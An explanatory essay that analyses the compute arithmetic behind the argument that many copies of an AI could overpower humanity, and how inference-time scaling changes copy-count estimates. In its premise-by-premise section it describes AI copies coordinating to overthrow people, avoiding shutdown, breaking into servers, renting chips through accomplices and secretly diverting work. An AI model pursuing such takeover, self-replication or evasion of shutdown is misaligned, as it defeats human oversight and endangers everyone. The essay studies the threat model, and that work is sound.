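# Inference-time scaling and the argument that many copies of an AI could take over

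## Training a model and running it

The many-copies argument about AI risk rests largely on arithmetic. Training one of the most capable AI models takes an enormous number of computer chips, and the same chips can then run the finished model, perhaps as millions of copies at once. If each copy could do roughly what a skilled person does, the copies together might be able to overpower humanity, even if no single copy were much more intelligent than a human. Inference-time scaling, which means using more computation on each task to get better answers, complicates this arithmetic because a copy that reasons for longer uses more hardware, so the same chips can run fewer copies. Both ideas depend on how much computation it takes to train a model and how much it takes to run one.

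### Parameters, tokens and operations

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the values of the parameters. The model's input and output are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A long answer therefore takes many passes through the same parameters, one for each token.

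Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the count for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training costs more. After the forward pass that yields a prediction comes a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text:

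*Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

*Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token produced*

Training compute here means all the operations used to produce the trained model, and inference compute means the operations used to run it on tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives an estimate of 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports 3.14 × 10²³. Producing one token with GPT-3 takes about 2 × 175 billion, or 350 billion, FLOP.

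GPT-3 is small by present standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. But more training compute does not reliably produce a better model. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

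Both rules need some care with newer models. Many of these are "mixtures of experts": the designers divide much of the network into parallel blocks, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, an example that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through, has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for any one token. The number to put into the rules is the 13 billion active parameters. (All 47 billion still have to sit in the chips' memory, so a model that is cheap in operations can be expensive in memory.)

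The rules also leave out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same omission. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this computation because they worked with passages of about a thousand tokens, but the amount per token rises with the length of the text. In their formula, it equals the 2-per-parameter term when the text's length in tokens is twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent one token inside the network). For a model 10,000 wide, that happens at 120,000 tokens. A model reasoning over very long texts can reach such lengths, and the simple rule then understates the computation needed to run it by half or more, unless its designers have found a form of attention that requires less.

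### A quantity and a rate

FLOP measure an amount of computation, as kilometres measure distance, while FLOP per second measure how fast a chip computes. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike, which is a serious mistake when working out how many copies of an AI a set of chips can run. Multiplying the rate by time gives the amount. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, an amount that Kaplan and colleagues call a petaflop-day.

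Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group calculates training compute, uses the example of Nvidia's V100 chip, which can in principle perform 125 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve only 30–50% of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. At 30%, a V100 does 37.5 trillion useful operations per second, or 3.24 × 10¹⁸ a day, and training GPT-3 would take about 97,000 chip-days. As a hypothetical example, a developer could run 3,240 chips for 30 days or 324 chips for 300 days, and the training compute would be the same.

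The day after training ends, the developer can run the finished model on the same chips. At 350 billion FLOP per token, each V100 could produce about 107 tokens per second, so 3,240 of them could produce about 347,000. If each copy of the model produces 10 tokens per second, the developer with 3,240 chips can run about 35,000 copies at once, and the developer with 324 chips can run about 3,500.

So the number of copies differs tenfold even though the model and the number of training operations are the same. Training compute alone doesn't determine how many copies can run. That also depends on the number and speed of the chips available, and a developer may own far more chips than it used for any single training run. Any claim that "the compute used to train the model could run so many copies" therefore depends on an unstated length of time.

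Training compute does fix a total amount of output. If the operations spent on training were spent again on inference, they would produce three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, regardless of the model's size, because 6 × parameters × training tokens divided by 2 × parameters is 3 × training tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same factor of three. For GPT-3 the total is 900 billion tokens, which 35,000 copies could produce in a month or 3,500 copies in ten months.

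The example generously assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it. Generating text one token at a time can leave a chip idle while it loads data from memory, and Epoch AI acknowledges that inference may face tighter limits of this kind than training does. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than one V100 has, so the chips would have to work in groups. Each group would store the parameters once and use them to run many copies, so the copies would share machines.

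### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and reasoning

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token across a vast body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that results. The standard measure of success is pre-training loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. Averaging over every token in a test text gives the overall loss, and lower is better.

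Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. This stage takes additional compute because the model must generate the attempts, which is inference carried out during training.

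Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce a long run of intermediate tokens before answering. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the approach famous. Because the cost of inference grows in proportion to the number of tokens, an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs about a hundred times as much as one that takes 100. On many tasks, the extra tokens improve the answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

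### Why attention moved to inference

In November 2024 The Information and TechCrunch reported that the leading labs were getting disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, discussed these reports in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Models substantially larger than GPT-4 were reportedly only modestly more useful, possibly because developers were running short of high-quality text. Shortly before the reports, OpenAI had announced o1 with a chart showing that its score on a hard mathematics test rose with both more reinforcement learning and more inference compute per problem. If pre-training was stalling and inference scaling was not, progress would come from using more compute on each task, and Ord asked how this would affect AI governance, including the number of copies. He did not claim to know that pre-training had stalled. The earlier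 version of his analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), considers a scenario in which pre-trained models stay at about the level of GPT-4 or improve slowly beyond it. By October 2025 he had raised that level to GPT-5.

Two years later, the reports seem to have been right about OpenAI at the time but wrong as a forecast. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss is close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, is the exception. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, finds that the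 loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

People disagree about how much to read into the bend. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then got the benefit of two years of research at once. If so, the jump was OpenAI catching up and is no guide to the future pace. Ord suspects an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he reports that OpenAI admits the test text is small. The catching-up explanation fits the dates well, but it assumes that pre-training is making progress again, so it doesn't support the view that pre-training has run out.

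Capability kept improving while pre-training stood still. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's general capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning were arriving. The causes are hard to separate because several changes came within the same few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and the use of reasoning tokens among them. One of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

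In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much pre-training and what comes after it each contribute to progress in open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal pre-training loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to the leading labs' closed models. If it does, better pre-training and what comes after it both matter a good deal, and it would be a mistake to calculate the number of copies as though all future gains had to come from longer reasoning.

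### Copies, capacity and motive

A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. All copies of a model share the same parameters but process different text, so one may be debugging a program while another drafts a contract. The copy count is the number of copies that a given stock of chips can run at the same time. A copy might do far more or far less work in a day than a person does, so the copy count is not equivalent to a number of human workers.

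Takeover capacity is the ability of AIs to overpower humanity if they tried. Whether they would try depends on what their training has led them to pursue and on what people direct them to do. The many-copies argument is only about capacity, so someone can accept all of its numbers and still expect AIs to remain obedient, or expect hostile AIs and still think the numbers are too small for a takeover. The evidence that bears on the argument concerns hardware, the cost of running models, and how much a large number of copies can get done together.

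## The many-copies argument, premise by premise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Earlier accounts of AI takeover mostly featured a machine far more intelligent than any person, which could invent new weapons or talk anyone into anything. Karnofsky retells that story without disputing it, but he thinks AIs would be dangerous even with only ordinary human abilities. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that people would worry about such a population, and so should also worry about a comparable number of AIs.

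Karnofsky doesn't number his premises, but there are six:

1. Someone trains an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training the system costs vastly more than running one copy of it.
3. The hardware that trained the system can run the copies.
4. The copies' work adds up, so a million copies get about as much done as a million workers.
5. The copies coordinate on one aim, which is to overthrow humanity.
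6. They can keep themselves running and turn their numbers into money, hardware and weapons.

If all six premises hold, the AIs could defeat all of humanity even if no single copy were more intelligent than a capable person. By "defeat", Karnofsky means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes premise 5, coordination, without arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that join forces against them, and he leaves the reasons to later essays.

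Inference-time scaling affects premise 2 first, because longer thinking increases the computation needed to run each copy but not the computation needed to train the model. It also complicates premises 1 and 4. A model might manage a remote worker's job only when it reasons at great length, so whether premise 1 is true depends on how much computation each task gets. And if the extra computation goes to many attempts at the same task, or to several agents working on it together, it takes many copies to do one worker's job, so counting each copy as a worker would overstate the size of the workforce.

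### Three hundred million years of work

The numbers are in one of Karnofsky's footnotes. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

*10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds*

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. If the developer used as much compute to run the model as it did to train it, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the number of employees at Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. It is also 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

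These are copy-years, which measure an amount of work and not a number of copies. How many copies can run at once depends on how quickly the developer's chips got through the 10³⁰ operations. If training took a year, the chips can run 317 million copies. But large training runs usually last closer to 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and a developer that finished in that time must have faster chips or more of them:

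*10¹⁶ seconds ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.16 billion copies at once*

Those copies would do 317 million years of work in the first 100 days and could then keep working, since the chips would still be there.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, also points out in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), that an AI can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a person with a full-time job. At that rate, 1.16 billion copies would work as many hours as 4.9 billion full-time workers, roughly the entire working-age population. So on Karnofsky's inputs, the AIs could match humanity's working hours before acquiring any more chips.

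Those inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines in a summary for lay readers, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Cotra starts from estimates that the human brain performs roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. She uses these as a guide to how much compute a comparable model would need to run, and then estimates how much it would take to train one.

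Much of the uncertainty about training compute comes from what Cotra calls the horizon, which is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Each training example takes far more compute if the model has to finish a month-long project before getting feedback than if it gets feedback after every word. A longer horizon therefore increases the compute needed to train the model but not to run it afterward, so the training compute could run more copies.

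Karnofsky chose figures that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run one copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute is about ten times her central estimate of what will be available in 2036, and near the 30th percentile of what she thinks training would take if the horizon is short. He says that her central assumptions would give even more copies, but later. The result depends heavily on the compute needed to run each copy. It falls from 300 million copy-years to 3 million at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the top of the range for the brain, and rises to 3 billion at 10¹³. Karnofsky also warns that the report is a bounding exercise and doesn't predict that transformative AI will arrive as one model from one enormous training run.

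### A formula that leaves out the model's size

For language models there is a way to estimate the number of copies without any guess about the brain. Suppose a developer trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text in *T* seconds, and each copy then produces *r* tokens per second. By the rules for counting operations, the chips must perform 6 × *N* × *D* / *T* operations per second during training, and running one copy takes 2 × *N* × *r* per second. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of copies:

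*copies = (6 × N × D / T) ÷ (2 × N × r) = 3 × D / (T × r)*

The number of copies is three times the number of training tokens, divided by the product of the training time in seconds and the tokens per second that each copy produces. The number of parameters cancels out because a model twice as large takes twice as much compute to run, but also twice as many chips to train on the same text in the same time.

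The formula assumes that the chips run the model as efficiently as they train it, which tends to overstate the number of copies. It also covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a token that the model generates and then learns from takes 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 to generate and 6 to train on, so the formula should multiply it by four instead of three. For GPT-3, with 300 billion training tokens, the hypothetical 30-day run and 10 tokens per second for each copy, the formula gives the same 35,000 copies as the chip-by-chip calculation.

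It also reproduces a well-known estimate for GPT-4. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the estimate in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). He said OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words per second each on the chips that had trained it. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or the amount of text it learned from, so Davidson inferred both from an estimated training compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He used a rule that DeepMind researchers derived in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla: for a given training compute, a developer gets the best model by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × *N* × 20 × *N*, or 120 × *N*². For GPT-4 that implies 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Davidson assumed that training took 115 days, which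 is 9.94 million seconds:

*3 × 10¹³ ÷ (9.94 × 10⁶ × 10) ≈ 302,000 copies*

(This treats a word as one token, although a word is usually slightly more.)

The estimate barely changes with newer figures for GPT-4. Epoch AI has since estimated the training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the training time as 90 to 100 days. With that compute and a training time of 95 days, the formula gives about 306,000 copies. The weakest input is the speed of ten tokens per second, which Davidson intended as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, allows 100 tokens per minute for a person's inner monologue. At that speed, Davidson's chips could run 1.8 million copies.

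Davidson then predicted 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text as the last, and would therefore need a hundred times the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute gives only ten times as many copies.

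At ten tokens per second, Karnofsky's 10¹⁶ seconds amount to 10¹⁷ tokens of output. By the formula, that much output implies about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens of training text, or 100,000 times as much as GPT-3 had. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule with 10³⁰ FLOP would instead train a much larger model on about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The chips used for a 100-day training run could then run 63 million copies rather than 1.16 billion.

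So the same training compute gives one-eighteenth as many copies, because Karnofsky in effect assumes a smaller model with far more training. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, since such models are cheaper to run, so the real figure could fall between the two. Sixty-three million copies would still be a very large workforce, but far fewer than the world's population, and the argument would then depend much more on premise 6, the copies' ability to multiply.

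### Who gets the chips

An AI developer can train a model once and every copy benefits, whereas each new member of a human profession has to be trained separately. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* treats this as a source of increasing returns, where output grows faster than inputs. In its example, a developer doubles both training compute and inference compute, and total output quadruples because the developer can run twice as many operations and the better-trained model gets more out of each one.

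The gap between training cost and running cost is partly the developer's choice. Epoch AI explains that a developer can spend more on training and get the same output with less inference, or do the reverse, though often only over a few orders of magnitude. This tradeoff affects the order in which the premises become true. A lab in a hurry could get a model that isn't quite good enough to do a remote worker's job by letting it reason at enormous length. Premise 1 would then become true sooner than training alone would allow, but while each copy was unusually expensive to run. The first human-level workers might therefore be few, with large numbers arriving only after running costs fell.

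Shulman described something close to this in his 2023 interview, more than a year before reasoning models became popular. He expected a period in which AIs weaker than people would make up for it in numbers, with "dumber AIs that are deployed thousands of times to equal one human worker". He mentions having a model answer a question many times and taking a majority vote, or searching through many possible moves, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did. If it took a thousand copies to equal one worker, Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would equal 300 workers, the staff of a medium-sized company.

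Premise 3 is that the training hardware can run the copies, but chips running copies can't train the next model at the same time. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises this problem against forecasts in which a lab switches all its training chips to running AI researchers. Its extremely rough guess is that a lab would use about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Copies that did AI research would take chips away from experiments, which the article considers the real bottleneck. If their ideas were no better than those of the best human researchers, the lab would do best to run none.

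This is a good objection to forecasts of very fast AI research, but it weakens the many-copies argument less, because that argument concerns how many copies the chips could run. On Inference Magazine's own figures, a lab has twice as many chips serving customers as training the next model. If it trained its current model on a similar share of its chips, the chips serving customers could run twice as many copies as the formula gives. Those copies would be doing customers' work, so to help in a takeover they would have to stop, or secretly do something else at the same time.

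A developer's fleet, meaning all the chips it can use, may be larger than the set of chips that trained the model. According to Lee, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took, so it could run about 70 times as many copies of GPT-4 as the original chips could. When a model takes this much compute to train and this little to run, there is a deployment overhang, meaning that its developer can put huge numbers of copies to work almost as soon as training ends.

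Karnofsky thinks an overhang would be dangerous even if people were cautious and ran only a few human-level AIs. The world would still have enough chips to run many more. One AI that broke into some servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more chips through human accomplices.

### What the argument takes for granted

Karnofsky says little about premise 4, that the copies' work adds up. In a footnote, he says a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and he expects the total to be at least as productive as several hundred million copies of a human-like model. Shulman says twice as many computers can run two instances, which can do two different jobs. That's clearly right when the jobs are separate, such as designing a chip and managing a factory machine, but it's less clear for a takeover, which is a single project whose parts depend on one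 another.

Premise 5, coordination, seems more plausible for copies of one model than for AIs in general, because the copies share all their parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes AI forecasts, counts them as a single mind. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagines a future with one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He describes this as "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

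Identical parameters don't guarantee a common purpose. Copies read different text and follow different users' instructions, and if two copies each wanted power for themselves, that shared desire would make them rivals. Sharing a model probably makes coordination easier, since each copy can predict fairly well what the others will do, but whether they cooperate still depends on what they want. Karnofsky goes further and considers AIs from different developers joining forces. He says only that they would have many ways to communicate in practice, such as opening email accounts and writing to one another.

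Premise 6 covers both survival and growth. Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs could probably find ways to avoid shutdown, and that competition between rival AIs wouldn't protect people if the AIs sided with one another. He relies on growth to get from several hundred million copies to billions. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research that let the same hardware run more copies, and each new copy could help with both.

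Shulman offers some evidence that growth of this kind could sustain itself. He cites a study of a period in which computing power per dollar rose a millionfold while the effort to improve it rose 18-fold. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase is just over four, so each doubling of effort brought almost five doublings of computing power per dollar. If AIs did the research, every doubling of computing would double the number of researchers, far more than the industry needed to maintain its pace.

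However, the historical figures describe human researchers, and Shulman accepts that growth would slow if something other than labour, such as factories, became scarce. He also points out that a better chip design improves only chips made afterwards, whereas better software works immediately on every existing chip. Software improvements could therefore increase the number of copies much sooner than new hardware could.

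### Copied minds, three kinds of superintelligence and a country of geniuses

The idea of an enormous copied workforce is older than language models. From the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson wrote about emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as the original person would. Once one em existed, anyone with hardware could copy it. Hanson expected the number of ems to grow until their wages fell to about the cost of running them. In his account, an em gets its human-level ability directly from the scanned brain, so the number of ems depends largely on how much each one costs to run.

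Shulman addressed the political side in a 2010 paper on what he called superorganisms, groups of copied emulations so loyal to the group that members will let themselves be deleted for its sake. He argued that competition would favour such groups, since they could cooperate in ways that ordinary people can't, and that they might override human values. That was an argument for premise 5, which Karnofsky later assumed. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing the 2022 essay with him. Karnofsky had already written about emulations, which he called digital people, in the series *Most Important Century*.

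In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. When Karnofsky writes that AIs could win without superintelligence, he means without the speed or quality forms. A billion well-coordinated copies would probably count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom expected the collective form to do best on problems that can be split into parts and solved separately, so in his account too, the collective's advantage depends heavily on whether the work can be divided.

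A developer can use the same chips to increase the number of copies, their speed or the quality of their work. Hardware that runs 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second can run roughly 30,000 copies at 100 tokens per second. With inference-time scaling, the developer can instead improve quality by running fewer copies that each do more computation before answering. The copy count alone is therefore a poor measure of takeover capacity, because a smaller group of copies is not always weaker.

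Later estimates differ mostly in which hardware they count. In 2023, Shulman started from the tens of millions of advanced AI chips made each year. He argued that if each chip could run software as efficient as a human mind, it would do the work of 40 or more of today's workers, because it would work around the clock and match the most capable and best-educated people. One year's chips would then do the work of hundreds of millions of workers.

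In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated how many copies could run on the chips he expected companies to own by the time they had human-level AI. He predicted many millions, "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", soon running at ten or more times human speed. He also assumed that the price per token of the best models would stay about the same across generations, noting that GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release. If running costs stay constant, a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies, whereas Davidson's method gives only ten times as many. But these are prices per token, and a model that reasons at length can use many more tokens on the same task.

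In October 2024 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the idea its most famous phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. He described millions of instances of one model that would run on the resources used to train it, work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and act independently or together, as people do. He expected clusters of the necessary size by about 2027. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* reports that in August 2025 his co-founder Jack Clark still thought this was on track, with such a system "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027".

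In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in full and turned to the dangers. He asks readers to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a country of 50 million such people appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He thinks this country would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He treats whether it would choose to as a separate question, and he rejects the view that AIs will inevitably seek power.

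Amodei's conclusion is close to Karnofsky's, but his premises are much stronger. He assumes 50 million AIs, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and much faster than a person. They would have the advantages of speed and quality that Bostrom describes as well as numbers, so their prospects are a poor guide to how 50 million copies of an ordinary remote worker would fare.

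## The number of copies that today's chips could run

Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses is a thought experiment, but several researchers have estimated how many copies real chips could run. Their estimates differ widely, even for the same hardware. One Epoch AI article gives figures of 100,000 and 80 million for the chips that OpenAI was using in 2025.

Such a wide gap is possible because the same chips can run different numbers of copies. A group of chips that produces 1,000 tokens per second could run 100 copies at 10 tokens per second or 10 copies at 100. If a person thinks at 10 tokens per second, and the AI needs ten times as many tokens to do the same job, the chips together do the work of ten people. An estimate therefore has to specify the chips, the speed of each copy and how much output counts as one worker's. Most of the recent estimates count human-equivalent workers, where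 one worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much as a person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do.

### From chips to workers

Epoch AI made its estimate in October 2025, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5. It used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and that 44% of them, about 480,000, were running models while the rest did training and experiments. Chips running a language model achieve only a small part of their peak speed. Epoch AI assumed 5–30% and estimated that the chips running models performed about 10²⁵ FLOP per day in total.

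One way to convert this into workers is to divide it by the computing power of a human brain. Epoch AI uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is within the range that Cotra considered:

*10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 116,000*

This calculation gives the figure of roughly 100,000 copies, which is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's computation. Cotra's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would give anything from 12 million down to 12,000. The method also doesn't describe GPT-5 well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which would require 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At ten tokens per second, a copy would use between 1 × 10¹² and 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, hundreds of times less than the figure for the brain. Either GPT-5 does its work with far less computation than a brain does, or an AI that could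 do everything a person can would need much more computation than GPT-5, or both.

The alternative is to count tokens. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The first divides 10²⁵ FLOP by the FLOP needed per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second starts from the about 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending each day. At 4,000 tokens each, those come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

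Epoch AI assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the 19 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips produce each day by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million people working eight-hour days. Fewer copies would be running at any moment, because each would work 24 hours a day and cover three of those shifts. At 220 million tokens per second, the chips could run about 26 million copies at human thinking speed.

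The larger problem is that a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. To adjust for this, Epoch AI used METR's tests, in which models attempt software tasks that METR has timed people doing. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. A person uses about 30,000 in an hour of thinking, so GPT-5 needs roughly 3 to 30 times as many. At that rate, GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a full day's work, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens are enough for the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

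Epoch AI didn't want to rely entirely on software tasks, because the exchange rate between human and AI tokens varies with the work. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. It therefore combined the thinking-speed and task-based methods, which gave a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the published numbers imply about 70 times.)

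The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so 7 million is a very loose estimate. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, and about 0.14% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. For the many-copies argument, the task-based method probably deserves more weight than thinking speed, because it measures what it takes to finish a piece of work. Its main weakness is the assumption that a full-day task needs eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task, when it may need more.

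Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to estimate how many human researchers' work AI could match. They assume that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a researcher's working day corresponds to 500,000 tokens, which gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies currently employ.

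Chan and colleagues start with about half as many tokens as Epoch AI but end up with almost three times as many workers, because they allow 500,000 tokens for a day's work, while Epoch AI's median implies about 2.7 million. The 500,000 figure is the average output of models on an AI research benchmark, in runs of up to eight hours. Models may need more than that to match a researcher's day of work. Chan and colleagues also make their estimate conditional on AIs as good as expert researchers costing about as much to run as today's models. If the first such AIs have to think for much longer, the estimate of 20 million workers will be too high.

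### Why memory limits the number

These estimates treat a company's token output as fixed, but it depends on how the company runs its copies, and particularly on memory.

To produce a token for one copy of a model, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. They also have to read that copy's cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the copy has handled so far, so that the chips don't have to recompute them for every new token. The chips can read the parameters once to produce a token for every copy in a batch, but they need a separate cache for each copy because each is working on different text. Adding copies to a batch therefore reduces the time spent reading parameters per token, but it also adds caches, which eventually fill the memory or take too long to read.

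Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read them in just under a millisecond. A copy with about 8,500 tokens of text has a cache of roughly 0.28 gigabytes, so the caches of 1,800 copies take as long to read as the parameters. Coding agents often handle much longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, each cache is 15 times as large, so the caches of 120 copies take that long to read.

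When reading a prompt, unlike when writing an answer, the chips can process all the tokens together. They read the parameters once for thousands of tokens, so computing speed becomes the limit. While one batch of answers waits for memory, operators can use the idle computing power to start on the next batch of prompts. Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 measured runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak computing speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a rack produced about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for around 550 copies per chip at ten tokens per second each.

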